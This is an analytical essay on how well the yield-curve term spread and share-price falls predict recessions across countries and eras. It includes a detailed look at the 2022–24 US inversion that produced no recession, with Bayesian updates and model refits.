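The next table shows Bernard and Gerlach's results for the spread alongside share-price results from VoxEU's *Do equity price drops foreshadow recessions?* (2011). Both sets of figures are in-sample. The spread figures are pseudo R-squareds for whether a country is in recession, from 1972 to 1993 (from 1977 for Belgium and the Netherlands). The share-price figures are AUROCs for whether a recession begins in the same quarter, from 1970 to 2011.

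| Country | Spread's best horizon, in quarters | Spread, pseudo R² at best horizon | Spread, pseudo R² at four quarters | Share prices, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2 | 0.722 | 0.544 | no evidence that they help |
| Canada | 1 | 0.578 | 0.175 | no evidence that they help |
| United States | 3 | 0.367 | 0.279 | 0.90 |
| France | 2 | 0.355 | 0.172 | 0.82 |
| Netherlands | 5 | 0.209 | 0.114 | not tested |
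| Belgium | 2 | 0.193 | 0.106 | not tested |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.85 |
| Japan | 1 | 0.064 | 0.006 | 0.91 |

The spread is statistically significant at some horizon in every country, but its strength varies more than tenfold. Bernard and Gerlach offer two main explanations. Japan regulated its financial markets heavily until the early 1980s, so Japanese interest rates may not have reflected what investors expected. Also, a central bank defending its exchange rate may raise short rates sharply for a while, which can invert the curve for reasons unrelated to a coming recession.

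The same spread also implies different recession probabilities in different countries. At a spread of zero, the probability of recession a year later was 25 percent in Canada, 41 percent in Germany and the United States, and 57 percent in Belgium. Pooling the countries' inversions into one count would hide these differences.

The spread did best in Germany and Canada, where share prices did not help, and worst in Japan, where share prices did best. This could be chance, since Bernard and Gerlach list only three to six recessions per country. The two sets of results also cover different years and events. Still, the pattern is a reason to distrust any single ranking for all countries.

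In *Harbingers of Recessions*, Bluedorn, Decressin and Terrones (2014) pooled data from the G7 countries for 1970 to 2012. They used inflation-adjusted share prices to predict whether a recession would start in the next quarter, which happened about 4 percent of the time, and got an AUROC of about 0.8. Adding the term spread, expected share-price volatility and oil prices barely improved the AUROC. They concluded that share prices are among the most useful predictors of a recession's start.

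This is consistent with the US ranking. In their data, a recession starts the quarter after output per person peaks, so the model uses share prices from the peak quarter. Share prices also beat the spread one quarter ahead in Estrella and Mishkin's test.

Much of the success of share prices in the US tests came from months when a recession was already under way. That objection does not apply to the G7 result, because Bluedorn and colleagues predicted only the start of recessions and still found that share prices had clear predictive value.

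False alarms remain common, however. In the VoxEU article, a fall of at least 5 percent in a quarter raised the average probability that a recession was starting to only about 20 percent in the United States and the United Kingdom, so about four in five such falls did not mark the start of a recession. The article also made a forecast before the outcome was known. In August 2011, after share prices had dropped, its model put the chance that a US recession would start that quarter at about 38 percent, eight times the usual figure, but no recession started. One miss at 38 percent does not discredit the model, but it should be counted in the model's record.

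Nyberg's study comes closest to a comparison at several horizons outside the United States. It uses probit models in which part of each month's risk reading carries over to the next. Nyberg fitted the models to data from 1972 onwards and tested them on data from 1995 to March 2007. The table gives the out-of-sample pseudo R-squared.

| Months ahead | US, spread only | US, with share returns | Germany, spread only | Germany, with share returns and the US–German interest-rate gap |
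|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Nyberg calls the domestic spread the primary predictor in both countries, but share returns are also significant. The added predictors improve forecasts a great deal up to six months ahead but not at all at twelve, which is similar to what Estrella and Mishkin found. The German improvement can't be attributed to share prices alone, because Nyberg also added the gap between US and German short-term interest rates.

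The test period has only one recession in each country, and both began in 2001, so they are closer to one test than two. The German spread also did much worse in that test than its earlier record suggested. In an ordinary probit without the carry-over, its pseudo R-squared was 0.69 in-sample from 1972 to 1994, but 0.02 out of sample at six months. The spread widened soon after the recession began, but the recession lasted until August 2003.

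Nyberg's paper also includes forecasts for months not yet known to be in a recession or an expansion. For January 2008, the first month of the next US recession, a model with the US and German term spreads and US share returns gave a recession probability of 61 percent, compared with 29 percent from the US spread alone. Both forecasts used data from six months earlier. The paper appeared in June 2008, half a year before the NBER announced the peak. This is a point in favour of combining indicators, though it doesn't separate the contribution of share prices from that of the German spread.

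The US pattern, with share prices useful close to a recession and the spread useful further ahead, seems to hold in Germany. It does not hold in Japan, where the domestic spread has almost no value four quarters ahead. We don't know whether it holds in the other countries, because Bernard and Gerlach did not test share prices and Bluedorn and colleagues tested only one horizon. More recent data may also weaken the case for the spread. Chinn and Kucko, in *The Predictive Power of the Yield Curve Across Countries and Time*, examined the United States and several other countries and found that the spread's predictive power had deteriorated, though less in Europe than elsewhere.

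### The spread under the gold standard

Earlier US recessions avoid the problem of simultaneous downturns, since they happened one after another. The difficulty is that the indicator changes.

A modern term spread compares two debts that investors consider equally safe. Payne, Szőke and colleagues (2024) find in *Costs of Financing US Federal Debt Under a Gold Standard* that US government debt carried a premium for default risk until the end of the nineteenth century. An early spread on government debt could therefore widen because investors doubted the government would repay, even if their expectations for the economy had not changed. Before the Civil War the US yield curve usually sloped downward, so a recession alarm triggered by a spread below zero would have been on most of the time.

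Researchers often use other securities instead. For the years before 1939, Goodhart and colleagues use the yield on consols, British government bonds with no repayment date, as the long rate. Bordo and Haubrich (2008), in *The Yield Curve as a Predictor of Growth*, subtract the rate on commercial paper from the yield on corporate bonds. These spreads are all long rates minus short rates, but they reflect different risks.

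Monetary policy was also different. Before the Federal Reserve opened in 1914, no US central bank raised short rates to fight inflation and then cut them afterwards. Under the gold standard, investors had less reason to expect lasting inflation, so expected inflation added less to long rates.

These differences make the early evidence a poor guide to today's hit rate, but it is useful for testing explanations of why the spread works. Gerlach and Stuart, in *The Slope of the Term Structure and Recessions*, studied monthly US data from 1857 to 1913 and found that the spread predicted recessions up to about 12 months ahead. The Fed's reactions therefore can't be the only reason the spread works. Share prices were also significant in their models, but business failures and industrial growth generally were not.

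The strength of the relation has varied, however. Bordo and Haubrich found that their spread predicted growth over 1875–1997 as a whole, but did so best after the Second World War. In an earlier NBER version of their study, they link this to the monetary system, finding that the spread tended to predict better when people had little confidence that inflation would stay low. An average over many decades therefore combines periods in which we should expect different results.

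### One hundred and fifty years of US data

Bouri, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting U.S. recessions using over 150 years of data*, used monthly data from January 1871 to March 2024. Their basic model contained the term spread, the short-term interest rate, inflation and whether the economy had recently been in recession. They then added four stock-market measures: return, volatility, how lopsided returns were and how extreme they were. They refitted the models every month, starting with data up to the end of 1899, and used LASSO and two related methods to limit overfitting. The table gives the out-of-sample AUROC with LASSO.

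| Months ahead | Basic model, including the spread | With stock-market measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.884 | 0.888 |
| 6 | 0.790 | 0.819 |
| 9 | 0.763 | 0.765 |
| 12 | 0.737 | 0.736 |

The stock-market measures clearly help only at six months, and the gain there is small. The reported p-value of 0.0007 may overstate the evidence, because neighbouring months are not independent tests.

Bouri and colleagues also counted how often one of their methods, the elastic net, kept each predictor as the sample grew. At six months it kept recent recession status every time, share returns and the short-term rate 94 percent of the time, and the term spread 91 percent. It kept no other predictor more than about 50 percent of the time. The similar percentages for share returns and the term spread don't show that the two forecast equally well, because a predictor can stay in the model every month and contribute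 very little. At 12 months the method kept almost everything, including a measure of lopsidedness in oil returns that it never dropped.

The six-month result also depends on the method. In a simpler logit model with share returns but none of the other stock-market measures, the gain was largest at 12 months, where the correlation between alarms and recessions rose from 0.09 to 0.23. This is hard to reconcile with the post-war studies, in which share prices have almost no predictive value a year ahead.

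The spread looks weaker in this long history too. In Berge's data for 1973–2013, the spread alone had an AUROC of 0.89 at 12 months, while here a model with the spread and three other predictors has an AUROC of only 0.74. Part of the difference may come from estimating several coefficients out of sample. But the lower AUROC also fits Bordo and Haubrich's finding that the spread did best after the war. The AUROC at six months also tended to rise as Bouri and colleagues added later years.

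Recessions also took up about 23 percent of months in the test period, nearly twice the share since 1960, so probabilities fitted to the full history would be too high for a modern forecaster unless the model allowed for the change. The study never tests share prices without the spread, so it shows that share prices add information to the spread but not which of the two forecasts better.

### Is 50 percent a fair benchmark?

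In a 2026 exercise on the blog Econbrowser, *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?*, Chen used monthly data from 1995 to 2025 for the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Chen fitted probit models on data through 2021 and scored their 12-month-ahead forecasts for 2022 to early 2026. One model used the spread alone, another added the short-term interest rate, and a third added the debt-service ratio, which measures the burden of debt payments on households and firms. None used share prices, so the exercise doesn't show how their forecasts compare with those of the spread.

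Adding the debt-service ratio improved the Brier score in five countries (Canada, Italy, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States) and worsened it in the other three. Chen's benchmark was 0.25, the Brier score of a forecaster who always says 50 percent. The best scores were generally well below that, which Chen took as a sign that the forecasts contained useful information.

It is a very weak sign. If recessions take up a share b of the test period, someone who always forecasts the same probability q scores

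(q − b)² + b(1 − b)

The Brier score of a constant forecast q is below 0.25 whenever q lies between 2b − 0.5 and 0.5, where b is the base rate. With a base rate of 12 percent, every constant forecast from zero to just under 50 percent therefore scores better than the 0.25 benchmark, although none of them gives any information about when recessions occur.

The NBER has dated no US recession in Chen's test period, which makes the benchmark even easier to meet. With no recessions, the Brier score is the average squared forecast probability. A forecast of 40 percent every month would score 0.16 and pass comfortably, while a constant forecast of 12 percent, the post-1960 base rate, would score 0.014.

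That second score is the benchmark, and Chen's US model with the spread alone almost certainly didn't beat it, because it gave a high probability of recession in 2024. In a test of about 50 months, three forecasts above 50 percent would put the model's score above 0.014 even if every other forecast were zero.

The same arithmetic limits what the US test can show about the debt-service ratio. With no recession to detect, a model can improve its score only by giving lower probabilities. Adding the ratio lowered the US probabilities when no recession came, which is a useful improvement, but the test can't show whether it would also have lowered them before a real recession. Chen suggests that some high probabilities may have reflected real economic weakness that never became an official recession. That may be true, especially where manufacturing shrank, but one could say the same about most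 of the false alarms from share prices.

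## What the 2022 false alarms do to each record

Chen's US test period contained no recession, although share prices had signalled one in June 2022 and the term spread had in November. The NBER had still not announced one by early December 2026, so both alarms were false. A false alarm could do more damage to the term spread's reputation, which had been much stronger.

### A bear market, an inversion and no recession

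The S&P 500 fell 25.4 percent between 3 January and 12 October 2022, according to Yardeni QuickTakes' *S&P 500's Comeback Kids*. The ratio of share prices to forecast profits dropped by 30 percent while forecast profits rose by 6.2 percent, which together account for the whole decline (0.70 × 1.062 = 0.74). Investors were paying less for each dollar of expected profit, but analysts didn't expect profits to shrink. In 1989, Harvey had warned about this kind of fall.

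In June, Bloomberg (2022) reported that, according to JPMorgan strategists, the S&P 500 implied an 85 percent chance of recession, based on its average fall of 26 percent in the past 11 recessions. They seem to have divided the index's fall at that point, 22 percent, by this average. This method ignores large falls that happened without a recession. The same division gives 98 percent at the October low and more than 100 percent for the 1987 crash, when the index lost more than 30 percent according to Macrobond.

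According to U.S. Bank, the inversion in daily yields lasted from 25 October 2022 to 13 December 2024. Xie reports in *The bond market's favorite recession signal is on the fritz* that by May 2023 the 10-year yield was more than 1.8 percentage points below the 3-month yield, the widest gap since 1981. The Federal Reserve was raising short rates quickly to bring inflation down, so the two false alarms probably had a common cause, as in 1966.

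The economy came closest to a recession in the first half of 2022, before the yield curve inverted. Fortune (2024) cites the economist Ryan Boyle, who notes that GDP fell in both quarters. Employment, production and spending looked healthier, and statisticians later revised one of the two falls into a gain. Even if those quarters had counted as a recession, neither indicator would have predicted it in time. The share-price alarm came in June, near the end of the period, and the spread would have missed the recession and then given a false alarm after it.

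Growth came close to zero again in the first and last quarters of 2025, but by the third quarter of 2026 it had reached an annual rate of 4.3 percent (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Unemployment was 4.1 percent in early December, its lowest in a year (EconoTimes, 2026, *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3*).

A recession that began now would be too late to count as a hit for either indicator. With an 18-month deadline, the share-price alarm expired in December 2023 and the term-spread alarm in May 2024. In the comments on Econbrowser's *The Recession Call Revisited*, a reader asked Menzie Chinn, a University of Wisconsin economist, whether the recession could still be coming. Chinn replied that the models forecast 12 months ahead and allowed six months either way. Even if that period is counted from the last month of the inversion, it ended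 in June 2026.

### What the spread models forecast

Based on the May 2023 spread, the New York Fed's equation gave a 71 percent probability of recession in May 2024, the highest since 1982, according to Benzinga. Econbrowser (2023) reported that Chinn's model gave 86 percent for the same month, or 89 percent with the pandemic excluded. In November 2024, Chinn published several more probabilities for January 2025, some from models that included the debt service ratio, which Chen also used.

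The last column of the table compares each forecast with the base rate since 1960, a 12 percent chance of recession. No recession occurred, so the column shows the probability of no recession under the base rate divided by its probability under the forecast.

| Model | Month forecast | Recession probability | Advantage of the base-rate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed equation | May 2024 | 71% | 3.0 |
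| Spread, fitted to 1986–2023 | May 2024 | 86% | 6.3 |
| The same, without the pandemic | May 2024 | 89% | 8.0 |
| Spread and short rate, 1986–2023 | January 2025 | 79% | 4.2 |
| Spread and short rate, 1986–2018 | January 2025 | 50% | 1.8 |
| The 1986–2023 model with the debt service ratio | January 2025 | 11% | 1.0 |
| The same, with foreign term spreads as well | January 2025 | 23% | 1.1 |

Chinn's recession probabilities for May 2024 were higher than the New York Fed's, probably because Chinn's data started in 1986. A recession had followed every earlier inversion in that period, and all of them were shallower than the 2023 inversion. The 86 percent estimate therefore came from extending a fitted curve well beyond the inversions used to fit it. The New York Fed's data include the very deep inversions of the early 1980s and the false alarm of 1966.

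The choice of sample years matters even more for January 2025. The same two predictors gave a recession probability of 79 percent with one sample and 50 percent with another.

### How far one case should move the estimate

Before 2022, recessions had followed eight of the spread's nine alarms, or 89 percent. With 2022 included, the share is eight out of ten, or 80 percent. These shares are only rough guides to the next inversion because they treat the frequency in a short record as the true probability. After one success in one alarm, the same method would put the chance of another success at 100 percent.

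A Bayesian estimate avoids this by starting from a prior, a statement of what we believed before seeing the record. A uniform prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The estimated chance that a recession follows the next alarm is then

(successes + 1) / (alarms + 2)

The 2022 false alarm lowered the term spread's share of correct alarms from 9 of 11 (82 percent) to 9 of 12 (75 percent). The table also shows this share for 20 percent falls in the S&P 500, before and after 2022. Four of the index's earlier alarms came after a recession had begun, so its share depends on how we count them.

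| Record | Before 2022 | With 2022 | Estimate before | Estimate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread below zero | 8 of 9 (89%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 82% | 75% |
| Spread below zero, from 1968 | 8 of 8 (100%) | 8 of 9 (89%) | 90% | 82% |
| S&P 500 down 20%, late alarms count as successes | 6 of 9 (67%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 64% | 58% |
| S&P 500 down 20%, late alarms left out | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 43% | 38% |

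With a uniform prior, a false alarm lowers the estimated probability for any indicator with nine earlier alarms by one-twelfth of its value. The estimate for the spread falls by seven percentage points and the estimate for share prices by five, because the spread's estimate was higher to begin with. Neither indicator's hit rate changes, because the false alarms added no recession to predict or miss.

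The second row shows why the failure got so much attention. Phillips (2026), in *Why the Treasury yield curve is in focus again*, writes that the spread predicted eight recessions in a row between 1969 and 2020 without a false positive. That is correct, but the streak starts just after the false alarm of 1966. Harvey made a similar count in Xie's article, saying that the spread was bound to give a false signal eventually and that "eight out of nine is pretty good". One failure is enough to refute the belief that the spread is a perfect indicator, but anyone who remembered 1966 only has to lower their estimate of its reliability.

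The change is also small compared with the existing uncertainty. With a uniform prior, the 95 percent credible interval for the spread's true success rate was 55 to 97 percent before 2022 and is now 48 to 94 percent.

We can also measure the change by comparing the claim that recessions follow 80 percent of inversions with the claim that they follow only half. The earlier record of eight successes and one failure was about 17 times as probable under the first claim as under the second. The 2022 false alarm is 2.5 times as probable under the second, so including it lowers the ratio to about 7, which still favours the first claim.

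### When a forecast of 60 percent fails

A well-calibrated forecaster's 60 percent forecasts will fail four times in ten, so a single failure can't show whether the right figure was 60 percent or 40. Rejecting the 60 percent figure at the usual 5 percent level would take four independent failures in a row (0.4⁴ is about 0.03, while 0.4³ is about 0.06). The spread has given two false alarms in more than 60 years, so that test won't be possible soon.

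The false alarm still counts against the forecast. A 60 percent forecast gave the actual outcome, no recession, a probability of 40 percent, and the base rate gave it 88 percent, so our odds should move towards the base rate by a factor of 2.2. The factor is 3.0 for the New York Fed's 71 percent forecast and 6.3 for Chinn's 86 percent. A factor of six is strong evidence against a model, but not enough to reject one that had a good record before. A single false alarm can rule out a model only if its forecast was 100 percent.

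A dozen consecutive monthly forecasts of 60 percent count for little more than one, because they all fail together if no recession starts.

The chance of avoiding a recession throughout a period can't be larger than the chance of avoiding one in any single month of it. If the New York Fed's 71 percent for May 2024 was right, the chance of getting through the whole period without a recession was at most 29 percent. If Chinn's 86 percent was right, it was at most 14 percent. Bad luck is therefore a less plausible explanation than it would be after a single forecast of 60 percent, but events with a one-in-seven chance do happen.

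### Fitting the models again

The term spread's false alarm affects a monthly regression more than a count of alarms, because the regression counts each month separately and so records about 25 failures instead of one. The inversion lasted more than 25 months, and no recession followed any of them a year later. There were only 34 such months in the 45 years from 1961 to 2005.

Chinn (2026), in *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024*, fitted a probit model with the term spread and the short-term interest rate, first to data from 1960–2018 and then to all data up to August 2026. The pseudo R-squared fell from 0.30 to 0.25. With an alarm threshold of 33 percent, the first version signaled every recession after 1960 except the pandemic recession, and gave a false alarm for 2024. The second version missed the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09 and still gave the false alarm.

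This is worse than the small fall in fit suggests, because the model fitted to all the data gives 2024 a higher probability than it gives those three recessions. Any alarm level low enough to catch one of them would also produce the false alarm. A shallow inversion was a strong signal before 2018, but the fitted probabilities for shallow inversions are lower now that the data include a deep inversion without a recession.

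The missing recession is only partly responsible, because the added years also include the pandemic recession, which the spread's month-12 forecasts largely missed.

Chinn and Laurent Ferrara obtained similar figures in a 2026 paper, which Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) summarises. The spread's pseudo R-squared was 0.33 in data up to 2019 and 0.26 in the full sample. Adding the debt service ratio raised the full-sample figure to 0.57. The larger model gave no false alarms and caught the recessions of 1990–91 and 2007–09.

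### Four explanations

Economists have offered several reasons for the missing recession, and each implies something different about other inversions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Chance | Recessions will follow future inversions about as often as before |
| A changed relationship | More inversions will pass without a recession, or recessions will come without an inversion |
| The term premium | A spread without the premium would have given a weaker signal in 2022–23, and should forecast better in other years too |
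| An omitted variable | The same added variable will separate true alarms from false ones in other periods and countries |

Chance is the simplest explanation for the 2022 failure. If 82 percent was the right estimate before 2022, a failure had an 18 percent probability. The main evidence against chance comes from other countries. Chen notes that the curve inverted in seven of the eight countries in 2022 and that recessions did not consistently follow. That would be unlikely by chance if the seven inversions were independent tests, but central banks were all fighting the same inflation, so the inversions were probably closer to one or two independent tests.

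We can't easily test whether the relationship has changed, because the United States has had only one clear inversion since 2020. Chinn and Ferrara found that the yield curve predicted recessions accurately in the United States, Canada and Germany before 2020 and less accurately afterwards, but either a changed relationship or bad luck could explain this. The earlier decline that Chinn and Kucko reported in 2014 had shown signs of reversing before the 2007–09 recession, so a loss of predictive power can evidently be temporary.

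The third explanation is that an unusually low term premium inverted the curve although investors did not expect a recession. Econbrowser's *Recession Probabilities in Light of the Ever-Receding Recession* supports part of this explanation. Its recession probability for 2024 never went above 50 percent in a model that removed the term premium from the spread, but did in the ordinary model.

The explanation fits other years poorly, though. The Federal Reserve's *Unpredictable Recessions* (2021) compared spreads with and without the premium and found that removing it lowered the AUROC at every horizon from zero to six quarters. At three quarters, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.78. Chinn and Ferrara also found that adding an estimate of the premium hardly changed the fit over the full sample. Removing the premium therefore helps with one case but makes the indicator worse in general.

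The fourth explanation has several versions, which conflict. Kiley (2023) argued in *Recession Signals and Business Cycle Dynamics*, published in January 2023, well before the outcome was known, that models relying on the yield curve exaggerate its signal when they leave out other information. Kiley found that the exaggeration was often small but was large in 2022. However, Kiley recommended adding variables that include unemployment and inflation, and in early 2022 low unemployment and high inflation pointed to a high risk of recession. Adding them improves the model but doesn't explain why no recession came.

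Expected unemployment does somewhat better. When Chinn and Ferrara added forecasters' expected change in unemployment and replaced the 3-month rate with the federal funds rate, the recession probability for 2024 fell below 40 percent. But these changes also made the model miss the recession of 2007–09.

In Xie's article, Harvey suggested that healthy household and company finances, the boom in artificial-intelligence investment and, above all, unusually heavy government spending may have prevented a recession. The government-spending explanation has some support from 1966, when military spending also helped the economy through a false alarm from the spread. But this evidence is weak, because any two false alarms would probably have something in common.

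### Is the debt service ratio an explanation or a fit?

The debt service ratio is the strongest candidate among the omitted variables. The mechanism is sensible, since higher interest rates do less damage when borrowers' payments are small relative to their incomes. But a pseudo R-squared of 0.57 in a sample that includes the failure is weak evidence by itself, because anyone who knows which alarm was false can look for a variable that was unusual at the time. In *Why has the inverted yield curve failed?*, the pseudonymous blogger New Deal democrat (2024) worried about such "just so" indicators and asked for either an economic reason or a testable prediction.

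The ratio is easier to defend than most variables found after the event. Borio and colleagues had proposed it as a recession predictor before the pandemic. *The Predictive Power of the Term Spread and Financial Variables*, a working paper by Chinn and Ferrara (2024), found that it often improved the fit considerably, as did foreign term spreads. When Chinn and Ferrara later fitted the model only to data from before 2020, it still gave no alarm for 2024 and signalled the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09. The 2024 outcome therefore did not influence those coefficients, although it may have influenced which variable people now emphasise.

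The weakness of Chinn's version for 1986–2018 is that it fits four coefficients (a constant, the spread, the short rate and the debt service ratio) to only three recessions. A model that flexible could match all three without capturing what caused any of them. It also gave a recession probability of zero for the months up to December 2024. No recession occurred in those months, but three past recessions are too few to justify that much certainty, and a pandemic or a war could have caused one.

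The evidence from other countries is mixed. Chinn and Ferrara report that the ratio explains the missing recession in Germany as well as in the United States. Chen found that adding the ratio raised Germany's recession probabilities substantially and made the forecasts less accurate. The two studies may have used different recession dates or covered different years, but a general explanation should not depend on such choices.

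The debt service ratio does more than fit one case, but it is not yet an established correction to the spread. If it works, future inversions should be followed by a recession when debt payments are heavy but not when they are light. A recession after an inversion with heavy debt payments would support both the ratio and the ordinary spread, so another inversion with light payments would be a more informative test.

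### Professional forecasters and the years since 2022

A model can be disappointing and still be better than the alternatives. In 2009 Glenn Rudebusch and John Williams compared a probit model based on the spread with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists regularly estimate how likely output is to fall in the coming quarters. The model predicted recessions better than the professionals, even though they could look at the spread and any other data. *The continuing power of the yield spread in forecasting recessions* repeated the comparison with the 2007–09 recession included, with different starting and ending dates, and with other measures of output, and the model still did better each time.

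Coe and Vahey (2025), in *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions*, extended the test to the end of 2023. They found that the spread still did relatively well at the survey's longer horizons, as did the alternative they tested, an index of financial conditions.

This favors the spread, but the update ends too early to include most of the failure. The curve inverted in the fourth quarter of 2022, so the first four-quarter-ahead forecast from an inverted curve is for the fourth quarter of 2023, the last quarter in the test. The spread models gave their highest recession probabilities for months in 2024. Professional forecasters also expected trouble in those years, and it would be useful to know whether their forecasts were less wrong than those based on the spread.

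Nobody seems to have published a matching re-test of share prices. The closest is a 2024 model by Hansen, which Billakanti and Shin cite. It combines the spread with the VIX and forecast recessions better than the spread alone in data from 1950 to 2022. However, the VIX does not measure share-price growth, and the data end before the outcome of the inversion was known. The long study by Bouri and colleagues runs to March 2024, so it includes the whole bear market, but it always combines share prices with the spread.

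A re-test would probably find that share prices had lost less accuracy as a forecaster than the term spread. The S&P 500 spent only 45 days of the 2022 bear market at least 20 percent below its high, while the spread was inverted for more than 25 months, so a regression would record far fewer false alarms for share prices. Share-price models also tend to give lower probabilities, which makes their errors smaller when no recession follows. The VoxEU model gave about a 38 percent probability of a US recession in 2011, which adds 0.14 to the sum of squared errors, while Chinn's term-spread estimate of 86 percent for May 2024 adds 0.74.
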